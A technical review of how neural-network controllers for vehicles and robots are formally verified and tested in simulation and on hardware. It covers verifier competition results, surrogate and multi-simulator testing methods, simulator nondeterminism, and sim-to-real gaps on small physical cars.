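VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The problems usually don't include a control loop, so most of the results are the mathematical counterpart of offline testing. The main track had 16 groups of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and 24 in 2026.

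Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

| Network | Parameters | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 s |
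| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 100 s |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 min on average |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve each problem in under two minutes.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard networks of different designs are to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16 but harder to verify, partly because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the choice of problems. Some VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel change, while the transformer problems exclude images that a simple method can already verify.

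Verifiers can also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and alpha-beta-CROWN had one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted them, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the result could reflect either a better method or a faulty one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

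Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the deployed network.

One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations at many chosen inputs and may declare a property true if it finds none, which is not a proof. In the main track, it correctly declared 204 properties true. It also gave two wrong answers about image-generating networks, apparently by declaring properties true when other tools found counterexamples. An error rate of about 1% might be acceptable for debugging.

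### Proofs about the whole loop

A closed-loop verifier must bound both the network and the plant over many steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control tasks. The table shows how long three of them took to complete a proof.

| Task | Hidden layers | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 units | 5 s, 50 commands | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
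| Steering a simple car to a goal | 1 of 500 | 10 s, 50 commands | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 commands | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 commands | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 commands | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 40 s, 40 commands | No proof | No result | No proof |

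No network in the competition has more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers. The navigation controller has about 4,600 parameters, and VGGNet-16 has about 30,000 times as many. The competition used the same 12 tasks as in 2025, and the tools proved and disproved almost the same cases as they did that year, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

The two navigation controllers are the same size, but CORA took 180 times longer on the one with standard training, which uses single states, than on the one trained on sets of nearby states. A developer can therefore make a proof much faster by training the controller with verification in mind.

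Each proof often covers only a small set of starting states. In the cruise control task, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the proof shows that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. It covers only starting speeds from 30 to 30.2 m/s for the controlled car and from 32 to 32.2 m/s for the car ahead. A developer would need many such proofs to cover ordinary driving, and a model of what else the car ahead might do.

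The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the starting set. CROWN-Reach had to divide the drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces, and its proof took almost an hour. JuliaReach could complete the proof only with the ranges of six variables cut to one-hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. In another task, a cart has to balance a pole for ten seconds, with a controller delay of only 0.02 seconds. CORA completed a proof after reducing the four starting ranges to 40% of their width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. The docking task remains unsolved, although its simulated runs look stable.

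The tools also found real failures. Of eight versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance task, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved three safe and found that the aircraft came too close in the other five. Both tools start with testing, simulating some runs to look for a failure before they attempt a proof.

A proof applies only to the plant and timing in the model. Three tools modeled a pendulum's controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it meets its target. The fourth, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously, and reported that the same controller fails. A proof that ignores the delays of a real computer could therefore fail to hold for the robot, even if it is correct for the model.

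### Controllers that use a camera

In the tasks above, the controller receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed. A controller with a camera receives an image instead, so the proof must cover every image the camera could record from every state in the set. No exact formula gives these images, because they also depend on lighting, weather and whatever else is in view.

A verifier can bound the effect of small changes to each pixel, but these changes correspond to very little physical movement. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in MetaRoom, a set described by Ladner and colleagues. In these problems, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025°, much less than even a slow car moves between two control commands.

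Another approach is to train a network that generates the camera images and join it to the controller. One benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The image generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs and about 203,000 parameters, and several tools solved all 60 problems. A second benchmark generates images of a car at a given distance and checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, but 12 of those answers were counterexamples rather than proofs.

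These results show that verifiers can handle image networks if there are few underlying inputs. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include glare or a dirty lens.

### Keeping the proof small

Supporters of verification can reply that a proof doesn't have to cover a large network directly. Many drones and industrial machines can use small controllers like those in the competition. For larger controllers, engineers have three main ways to reduce the work of verification.

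One approach is to prove a condition that holds at every step, so the length of the run doesn't matter. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step makes V smaller, the plant settles at the target. In the robot example, V = x² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its value. Similarly, a barrier function establishes safety by marking out a region that the plant can never leave.

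Such a condition combines the plant, the controller and V in one expression, so a tool built for single networks can check it. VNN-COMP included 80 problems of this kind for a simplified drone, with 275 parameters in total. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12. A small network trained to approximate the physical equations modelled the drone's motion, so the proofs depend on how accurate that approximation is.

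Engineers can also replace the controller with a simpler abstraction, such as a set of linear formulas with an error margin. In the taxiing problems, the verifier must determine whether the camera controller always stays within such a margin. Once it has proved this, engineers can analyze the loop with the formulas instead of the network. A wide margin makes the verifier's proof easier but loosens the bounds on the loop.

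Finally, a run-time safety filter checks each command before the plant receives it. Suppose a robot must keep x between −1 and 1. The filter passes a command u if x + u is in that range, and otherwise replaces it with −0.5x. If the current state is in range, the next state is too, whatever the network outputs. The proof takes two lines and does not depend on the network's size.

This guarantee covers safety but not usefulness, since the filter might override a bad network at almost every step. A real plant may have no safe command left by the time the filter reacts, like a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop, so the allowed region has to exclude such states. The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the robot is at x = 1.0 but its camera system estimates 0.7, the filter will allow a move of 0.3 and send the robot to 1.3.

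## Whether cheaper substitutes for simulation find the same failures

Few driving systems are small enough for a proof of the whole loop, so their developers depend on simulation, and detailed simulators are slow. When Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, tested a driving system in CARLA, each run took five to ten minutes. Testers can reduce the number of detailed runs in several ways, and each can hide different failures:

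- They can train a classifier to predict from the configuration whether a test will pass, and skip the tests it expects to pass. If a prediction is wrong, nobody runs the test and the failure stays hidden.
- They can let a surrogate estimate the fitness score that guides a search. A wrong estimate can hide a whole group of failures, because the search discards the configuration and never produces the similar ones that would have come from it.
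- They can run some tests in a simpler simulator. This hides failures that depend on whatever the simulator leaves out, such as an obstacle that the laser scanner misses or a loss of tyre grip.

The opposite mistake, predicting a failure that doesn't occur, only wastes time if the tester confirms every failure in the detailed simulator.

### Skipping tests that look safe

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2023) presents SDC-Scissor, a classifier that predicts whether a car will fail a lane-keeping test. Each test is a single flat road on a sunny day, and the car fails if it leaves its lane. SDC-Scissor predicts the outcome from the road's length, the number of turns, and their angles and radii. The tester then runs only the tests predicted to fail.

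The experiments used two driving programs in the simulator BeamNG.tech. BeamNG.AI comes with the simulator and has a setting for how aggressively it drives. Driver.AI is more careful and calculates a safe speed for each turn from the turn's radius and the road's friction.

For BeamNG.AI at a moderate setting, the best classifier caught about 80% of the failing tests, and about 65% of the tests it selected failed. The researchers also tried it on a pool in which only about 5% of the tests fail. The table shows totals over 30 rounds.

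| Actual result | Selected and run | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 10 |
| Pass | 260 | 549 |

The classifier found 80% of the failures with 35% of the runs, or about 2.3 times as many failures per run as random selection. A passing test took about 24 seconds, so skipping 549 of them saved 3.7 hours. A developer looking for faults to fix would probably accept missing ten failures, but one trying to show that failures are rare could not, because missing them would make the controller look safer than it is.

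The classifier was much less useful for Driver.AI, which failed 19% of its tests. The classifier caught only 57% of those failures, and 23% of the tests it selected failed, barely more than random selection would give. A classifier trained on one driver also did worse on the other, so developers who change a controller substantially may need new training data.

Even a very simple rule can be hard to improve on. In another comparison, 80% of the tests chosen by the best classifiers failed, against 60% when the researchers picked the longest roads. Judging by these percentages, each method seems to have chosen only ten tests, in which case the difference is two tests.

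### Searching with predicted scores

The method that Ul Haq and colleagues developed, SAMOTA, keeps the genetic search but replaces most of its simulator runs with predictions. They used it to test Pylot, a driving system with separate networks for tasks such as detecting traffic lights and tracking obstacles. Like MOSA, SAMOTA is a many-objective search, and it tries to make Pylot violate six requirements. After simulating a few initial tests, SAMOTA works as follows:

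1. Train a "global" surrogate for each requirement that Pylot has not yet violated, using every test simulated so far.
2. Run the genetic search for many generations on the surrogates' predicted scores.
3. For each requirement, simulate the candidate that looks most dangerous and the candidate with the most uncertain prediction.
4. Take the most dangerous 20% of the simulated tests for each requirement, group similar ones into clusters, and train a "local" surrogate on each cluster.
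5. Search with each local surrogate and simulate the most dangerous candidate it finds.
6. Add the new results to the training data and repeat from step 1 until the time runs out.

The global surrogates show roughly where the dangerous tests are, and the local ones cover small regions in more detail. The clusters matter because the most dangerous tests may lie far apart. In a separate experiment, using one surrogate per cluster led to significantly more dangerous tests than using a single surrogate for all clusters.

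Each global surrogate combines three models of different types, and SAMOTA measures uncertainty by the largest difference between their predictions. Suppose the models predict minimum distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 m for one candidate, and 4, 5 and 12 m for another. SAMOTA simulates the first because it looks more dangerous, and the second because its predictions differ by up to 8 m. The result of the second run improves the surrogates where they were least reliable.

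This doesn't help when the models all make the same wrong prediction. If every simulated test in some region has passed by a wide margin, all three models may predict that the whole region is safe. SAMOTA is then unlikely to simulate more tests there and can miss a small pocket of failures.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran 20 two-hour sessions with each method. SAMOTA made Pylot violate significantly more of the six requirements than random testing, MOSA or FITEST did. In a random pairing of a SAMOTA session with a session of another method, the SAMOTA session would find more violated requirements about 74% to 82% of the time, counting ties as half. MOSA and FITEST did no better than random testing. They completed only about five generations per session, while SAMOTA completed more than 800.

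SAMOTA needs some data before its surrogates become useful. Without any initial data, it trailed MOSA for the first 40 minutes. A version that started with 587 simulated tests led from the beginning, but at five to ten minutes each, those tests would take 49 to 98 hours, which the two-hour limit doesn't appear to include. The two versions did not differ significantly by the end of the session, so SAMOTA's final advantage doesn't depend on the initial tests.

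The study measured how many of the six requirements each method violated at least once, which says little about how many separate faults Pylot has. It also covered only one driving system. Since the same researchers' comparison of MORLOT with random testing did not hold up when Giamattei and colleagues repeated it, an independent replication of SAMOTA would be valuable. (Surrogates also exist for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including INDAGO and DreamTest.)

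### Choosing between a fast and a detailed simulator

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) runs the driving software in a fast simulator instead of using a surrogate to predict how it will behave. A trained classifier then predicts when to trust the simulator's result. The study tested two driving systems that also run on research cars, in three scenarios with four simulators.

| Driving system | Scenario | Detailed simulator | Fast simulator | Failure |
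|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini | A pedestrian crosses the road | CARLA | A simple one supplied with Autoware Mini | The moving car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian |
| Autoware Mini | A slower car cuts in | CARLA | The same simple one | Time-to-collision falls below 0.5 s |
| FrenetiX | Lane change in highway traffic | BeamNG.tech | CommonRoad | The car comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle or misses its goal by over 2 m |

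In CARLA, Autoware Mini has to detect obstacles from laser scans. Its fast simulator gives it the obstacles' true positions instead and moves the car with a bicycle model. FrenetiX is a conventional planner that generates many possible paths and selects one, so its results are only indirect evidence about learned controllers.

SimFusion works in four steps:

1. Run a sample of configurations in both simulators and record whether the pass/fail results agree. Sorokin and colleagues used 592 configurations across the three scenarios.
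2. Train a classifier to predict from a configuration how likely the simulators are to agree.
3. During a genetic search, run each new configuration in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the detailed one.
4. Repeat any failures from the fast simulator in the detailed simulator, and count only those that occur there too.

In the first step, the simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware Mini tests and 62.3% of the FrenetiX tests. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of the tests failed in both simulators.

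The paper's more detailed figures match the two agreement rates only if the driving systems are swapped. They also imply that the fast simulators' false alarms outnumbered the failures they missed, which contradicts the text. Whether the figures or the text are right, the fast simulators missed at least about three-quarters of the failures that the detailed simulators found.

The main experiment compared SimFusion with a search in each simulator alone and with a search using a surrogate. Each method had six sessions per scenario. Including the other experiments, the study took more than 27,000 simulator runs and about 480 hours. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per session.

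| Scenario and time limit | Fast only | Detailed only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average across the scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also used 31% fewer detailed simulations than the detailed-only search. The time limits don't include the runs that confirmed failures from the fast simulator.

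SimFusion also found more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped all the failures by features such as speed and minimum distance. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's failures fell into 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for detailed simulation alone and 11% for the surrogate method. But SimFusion's failures were spread less evenly across the groups than the other methods' failures, so many of the 247 may be variations on a few situations.

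To look for failures that the fast simulator had missed, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the tests that had passed in it and ran them in the detailed simulator. There, 20% of the sampled pedestrian tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed. SimFusion ran about 1,000 pedestrian tests only in the fast simulator, so it may have missed up to about 200 failures in that scenario, compared with the 1,481 it found.

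### The limit on the time saved

If a fraction f of the tests runs k times faster and the rest take as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

The fast simulators were 1.8 (pedestrian) to 4 (lane change) times faster. If 80% of the tests ran in them, the overall speed-up would be about 1.6 to 2.5. Even an infinitely fast simulator would give a speed-up of only 5, because the other 20% of the tests would still take the full time. Skipping a test is equivalent to running it in an infinitely fast simulator, so SDC-Scissor's speed-up is at most 1 / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of tests it skips.

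SimFusion sent far fewer than 80% of its tests to the fast simulator. The next table compares the speed-up from the formula with the number of tests SimFusion completed relative to detailed simulation alone.

| Scenario | Share of tests in fast simulator | k | Calculated speed-up | Tests completed, relative to detailed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 41% | 1.8 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Cut-in | 28% | 1.9 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
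| Lane change | 54% | 4.0 | 1.68 | 1.69 |

Speed therefore explains only part of the result. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion completed fewer tests than detailed simulation alone but found 38% more failures, because 58% of its tests failed, compared with 40% for detailed simulation. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the search benefits from combining information from two simulators. Another possibility is that tests in the fast simulator usually pass by a wide margin, so the search discards them and concentrates on areas where the detailed simulator has already found failures. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

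The headline results exclude the time spent running the training configurations in both simulators, which was 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Sorokin and colleagues include this time in a separate calculation. Spreading it over six sessions raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. The surrogate method's average was 99 seconds, including its own training.

These figures match the pedestrian scenario, where a team that ran only one session would do worse with SimFusion. If the full 7.4 hours of training are added to three hours of testing, SimFusion takes about 152 seconds to find each failure, against 142 seconds for detailed simulation alone. With two sessions, SimFusion's figure falls to 98 seconds, so the training time is easy to recover if the driving system stays the same. A retrained network may fail in different places, which could change where the simulators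 agree and require new training runs.

### Predicting behaviour or predicting agreement

Sorokin and colleagues argue that learning whether two simulators agree is easier than learning how a driving system behaves. The classifier only has to answer yes or no, while a surrogate has to predict a score that depends on perception, planning, control and traffic together. The fast simulator already runs the real planning software, so the classifier only has to learn where its simplifications matter. SimFusion's higher failure counts in all three scenarios support this argument.

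However, the classifiers' F1 scores are weak evidence that they learned much. These scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware Mini scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX. The paper doesn't say whether agreement or disagreement counts as the positive class. If it is agreement, a rule that always predicted "agree" would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX, given the stated agreement rates.

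Sorokin and colleagues also ran a version of SimFusion that chose the simulator at random. The standard version, which uses a classifier to predict when the two simulators agree, found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. If the 22% applies to the average in the results table, random choice would have found about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, compared with 16 for detailed simulation alone and 44 for SimFusion. About 70% of the improvement would then come from mixing the two simulators and the rest from the classifier's predictions. The same calculation gives a similar share for Autoware Mini. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the gains come from the learned model rather than from combining two simulators.

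The surrogate in this comparison may also have been weak. It skips the simulator if the predicted score is further from the pass/fail limit than the surrogate's average error, but individual errors can be larger than the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a test with a predicted pass at exactly that margin has about a 21% chance of failing. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate method evaluated 825 tests per session but found fewer failures than detailed simulation alone, which suggests that it relied on too many wrong predictions. SimFusion's experiments did not include SAMOTA, which simulates its most uncertain candidates and retrains its surrogates in every cycle.

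There is good evidence that mixing simulators can outperform one kind of surrogate, but not yet that agreement between simulators is easier to learn in general. The choice may also depend on the controller. SimFusion needs a fast simulator that can run the same software, so if the network needs camera images, a simulator that provides only object positions won't work. A surrogate needs only the configurations and their results. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that some methods combine the two ideas, using a surrogate to choose the next test and accounting for the different costs of simulated and real-world tests.

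### Why more failures per hour don't give a failure rate

In the pedestrian scenario, an average of 2% of tests led to a confirmed failure with the fast simulator alone, 20% with detailed simulation alone, 55% with the surrogate and 60% with SimFusion. Every method tested the same driving system over the same ranges of speeds and distances, so the differences come from how each method chose and ran its tests. The percentages don't show how often the car would fail to avoid a real pedestrian.

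A fast simulator could still help to estimate a failure rate if the tester drew configurations at random from a model of real traffic. The tester would run all of them in the fast simulator and a random subset in the detailed one as well:

estimated failure rate = failure rate of all tests in the fast simulator + (failure rate of the subset in the detailed simulator − failure rate of the subset in the fast simulator)

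The subset has to include tests that look safe, since these may hide failures. SimFusion keeps most of these tests out of the detailed simulator.

This method also needs much closer agreement between the two simulators than Sorokin and colleagues found. Suppose 5% of the tests fail in the detailed simulator and the two simulators' pass/fail results differ on 20%. The correction in brackets then has a standard error about twice that of the subset's detailed failure rate, so the tester would get a more precise estimate by using that failure rate alone.

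## Whether failures found in simulation occur on hardware

Even a detailed simulator is a substitute for the vehicle, so its results can be wrong. A simulated failure may be a false alarm that the real car would avoid, which wastes engineers' time. It is more dangerous when the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, because the result gives false confidence. Physical tests are slow, so it makes sense to check first whether a failure recurs when the test is repeated in the same simulator, and whether it also occurs in a different one.

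### Repeating a test in the same simulator

Many driving simulators, including CARLA, run on game engines, which can play out the same scene slightly differently each time. This matters little to players, who want smooth, fast graphics, but it is a problem for testers. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeatedly ran scenes with cars and pedestrians in CARLA, using the same actions each time. The positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm. They regarded 1 cm as acceptable for tests in a town, and CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer was at 75% load or less and the run stopped at the first vehicle collision.

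The actions were fixed, so the variation came from the simulator rather than a controller. For comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues counted a test as failed if the car strayed about 1 m from the lane centre. A variation of 59 cm could easily change the result of a test near that limit.

One cause is the length of the time step. A game engine repeatedly reads its inputs, moves the objects and draws a picture. Many games set the length of each physics step to the time the last picture took, so the steps get longer when the computer is busy. Suppose a simple simulator moves a car at its current speed for each step, then reduces the speed. A car braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² should stop after 10 m. It stops after 10.10 m with steps of 0.02 seconds and after 10.25 m with steps of 0.05 seconds, so it would hit a pedestrian standing 10.2 m away only with the longer steps.

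Fixed time steps solve this problem, but runs can still differ when several processor cores share the work, since the order in which they finish can vary. The order matters because computers round their results. For example, in standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone does not make runs differ, because the same operations in the same order always give the same error. Collisions probably magnify tiny differences, which may be why the runs stayed consistent only up to the first collision.

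The controller and its connection to the simulator add variation too. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a simulated mobile robot controlled by a neural network. The network's computing time fluctuates, and its messages arrive with varying delays. They also studied software that assigns lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but the software's genetic algorithm makes random choices, so the same test can still give different results.

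A test is flaky if its result changes between runs although nobody deliberately changed anything. Amini and colleagues measured how common this is in tests of several driving systems. According to Valle and colleagues, "soft" flakiness, in which the measured scores vary, occurred in 4% to 68% of the generated tests, depending on the set-up. "Hard" flakiness, in which the verdict switches between pass and fail, reached 74% in some set-ups. Rerunning the tests also changed how many failures the researchers counted.

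Flakiness is a particular problem for search-based testing, because the search keeps the tests with the worst results, including those whose results were bad only by chance. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance in 1% of its runs, a tester who runs each test once can expect ten failures. Repeating those ten tests once would most likely produce no failures.

Engineers can sometimes make a failure easier to reproduce by shortening the test. Delta debugging removes part of a failing test, reruns the rest and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. With a flaky simulator, one rerun isn't enough to tell whether the removed part mattered, so Valle and colleagues compare the results of repeated runs. For both the robot and the lifts, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The researchers believe the removed parts had mainly added random effects.

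### Looking for agreement between simulators

A failure that recurs in every run may still be due to a flaw in the simulator. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), the same lane-keeping network drove the same 70 m road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The paper also cites Borg and colleagues, who tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators and got inconsistent results.

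Their method, MultiSim, runs every test in two simulators during a genetic search. It gives each road several scores:

- the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each simulator
- the difference between those distances, which the search tries to keep small
- how much the road differs from earlier ones, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same failure

MultiSim reports a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 m in both simulators. To check the results, the researchers reran a sample of the failing roads five times each in a third simulator and called a failure valid if the car failed every time. The study included no physical car, so "valid" means only that the failure also occurs in another simulator.

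On average, 70% of MultiSim's sampled failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method by Biagiola and colleagues, which searches separately in two simulators and combines the results, reached 65%. The best pair of simulators depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for a convolutional network called DAVE-2 and 98% for a vision transformer, but only 26% for TCP, a network that also receives a planned path. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. A tester with a new network would need to try several pairs before knowing which to choose.

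The percentages are also biased towards MultiSim, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in two. The number of valid failures is a fairer comparison. For DAVE-2, the best pair of simulators found 23 valid failures per session on average, and Udacity alone found about as many. For TCP, the two pairs that included Udacity found more than any single simulator.

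Checking failures afterwards also takes much less time than searching for them. In the study, the searches took about 1,395 hours, while checking more than 6,000 failing tests took just over 25 hours. For a network like DAVE-2, a tester might therefore do just as well by searching in one simulator and rerunning the failures in others.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when BeamNG and Donkey would disagree, so that MultiSim could skip those roads. This increased the number of valid failures by an average of 38% across the three networks. Most of the gain came from TCP, where the number rose from 4.1 to 8.3 per session. It rose from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and from 15.5 to 15.8 for the transformer.

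For DAVE-2, most of the predicted disagreements between simulators were on roads near the limit of what the car could handle. This makes sense, since a small difference between simulators can change the result only there. Skipping these roads avoids false alarms, but it also removes the tests that would show where the limit is.

An agreement rule discards real failures if only one simulator reproduces them. In BeamNG, the car driven by DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on a short stretch of road before a left turn, but in Donkey it stayed in its lane. If a real car behaved like the one in BeamNG, MultiSim would have discarded a real failure. The simulated car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the others, which may explain many of the failures that occurred only there. A real car with the same steering limit might also have those failures.

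Strict rules can discard many real failures. If each simulator independently reproduces 80% of real failures, requiring two simulators to agree keeps 64% of them, and requiring three keeps 51%. A car that fails a test in 80% of runs is clearly unsafe, but the five-run rule would usually reject that test, because the chance of five failures in a row is only 33%.

Agreement between the simulators also doesn't rule out errors they share. Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, and all three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. If glare makes a network fail, tests in all three simulators will miss the failure. It is therefore safer to use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, and to treat disagreement as a reason for a physical test.

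### The same image faults in simulation and on a track

*Mind the Gap!* compared a simulated car with a physical one at 1:16 scale. Three types of lane-keeping network drove around an 11 m track while software altered the camera images in real time, for example with blur, noise or fog. There were 19 kinds of alteration at five strengths, and each of the 285 combinations of network, alteration and strength was tested for one lap in simulation and one on the physical track.

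| Result of the lap | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

The total number of failures was similar in simulation and on the physical car, but the physical car recovered much less often. The researchers gave each lap a severity score based on whether the car recovered and how early it left the road. The score was the same in both settings for 165 combinations (58%), worse on the physical car for 76, and worse in simulation for 44.

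The pass/fail results agreed more often, in about 85% of cases. Simulated failures matched the track result about 91% of the time, and simulated passes about 71%. According to the paper's breakdown, 25 of the 86 combinations that passed in simulation failed on the track, although its other totals give 88 simulated passes. By subtraction, about 18 of the 197 that failed in simulation passed on the track. The 91% is less impressive given that the physical car failed 72% of all its laps.

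The network's uncertainty in simulation helped to identify the unreliable passes. To measure it, the researchers ran each image through the network many times with different units switched off at random, and calculated how much the steering angle varied. Physically testing only the more uncertain half of the simulated passes would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures with 44 fewer tests.

Deliberate attacks had the opposite result. The researchers added a fixed pattern to every image, calculated to make the network steer left or right. This caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 physical ones, and no physical result was worse than its simulated counterpart. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the attack, since simulated pixels are more predictable.

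These differences are hard to attribute to the reality gap alone. The researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so both the network and the setting differ in each comparison. They also ran each combination only once per setting, and some results would probably have changed if they had repeated the lap in the same setting.

### One small car tested in four ways

Lambertenghi and colleagues avoided both problems by using the same controllers in every mode and repeating each test three to eight times. The modes were SIL, ViL (a real car with simulated sensor data), mixed reality (simulated obstacles in real sensor data), and fully physical drives.

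The tests covered two driving systems. One was a DAVE-2 network, trained on about 180,000 real images, that maps camera images to commands. The other was a modular system that groups the points from a depth sensor into obstacles and plans a path around them. It uses no learned perception, so its results are only indirect evidence about learned controllers.

In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections of a track in the room where the network was trained. In the hard one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The third scenario took place in a room not used in training, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background. The table shows the number of failed runs.

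| System and scenario | Physical | SIL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

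For the network, SIL gave a false alarm in the hard scenario and false confidence in the new room. It missed all the failures of the modular system. Mixed reality gave the same failure count as the physical drives in every row. In the hard scenario, the modular system also hit obstacles at the same place in mixed reality as in the physical drives, though it left the lane at slightly different points.

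With so few runs, some of these differences are much stronger evidence than others. If SIL and physical drives had the same failure rate, a split as extreme as five failures to none would occur less than 1% of the time. The corresponding probability is about 8% for the modular system's four failures to none and 10% for the network's three to none in the new room. The modular system's two failures in ViL and four on the physical car are compatible with equal failure rates. The identical count of four in mixed reality is also only weak evidence that the failure rates match, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with any rate from about 16% to 84%.

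### Whether images or motion caused the difference

A simulated test can differ from a physical one in what the sensors detect (the perception gap) and in how the car responds to commands (the actuation gap). Both contribute to the difference in how the car drives (the behaviour gap).

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the behaviour gap with the Fréchet distance between two paths. This is the length of the shortest rope that could join two people as they walk the paths from start to finish, each at any speed but without turning back. For the actuation gap, they sent the same recorded commands to the simulated and physical cars. For the perception gap, they compared sensor data from matching positions. The table shows how far some results were from those of the physical drives.

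| Measure | SIL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the network, hard scenario | 3.25 m | 3.55 m | 0.30 m |
| Path of the modular system, hard scenario | 1.37 m | 1.49 m | 0.84 m |
| Path of the network, new room | 3.73 m | Not run | 0.40 m |
| Path through a sharp turn along fixed waypoints | 0.38 m | 0.01 m | Not measured |
| Radius of left turns (1.79 m on the physical car) | 0.81 m too small | No difference | Not measured |
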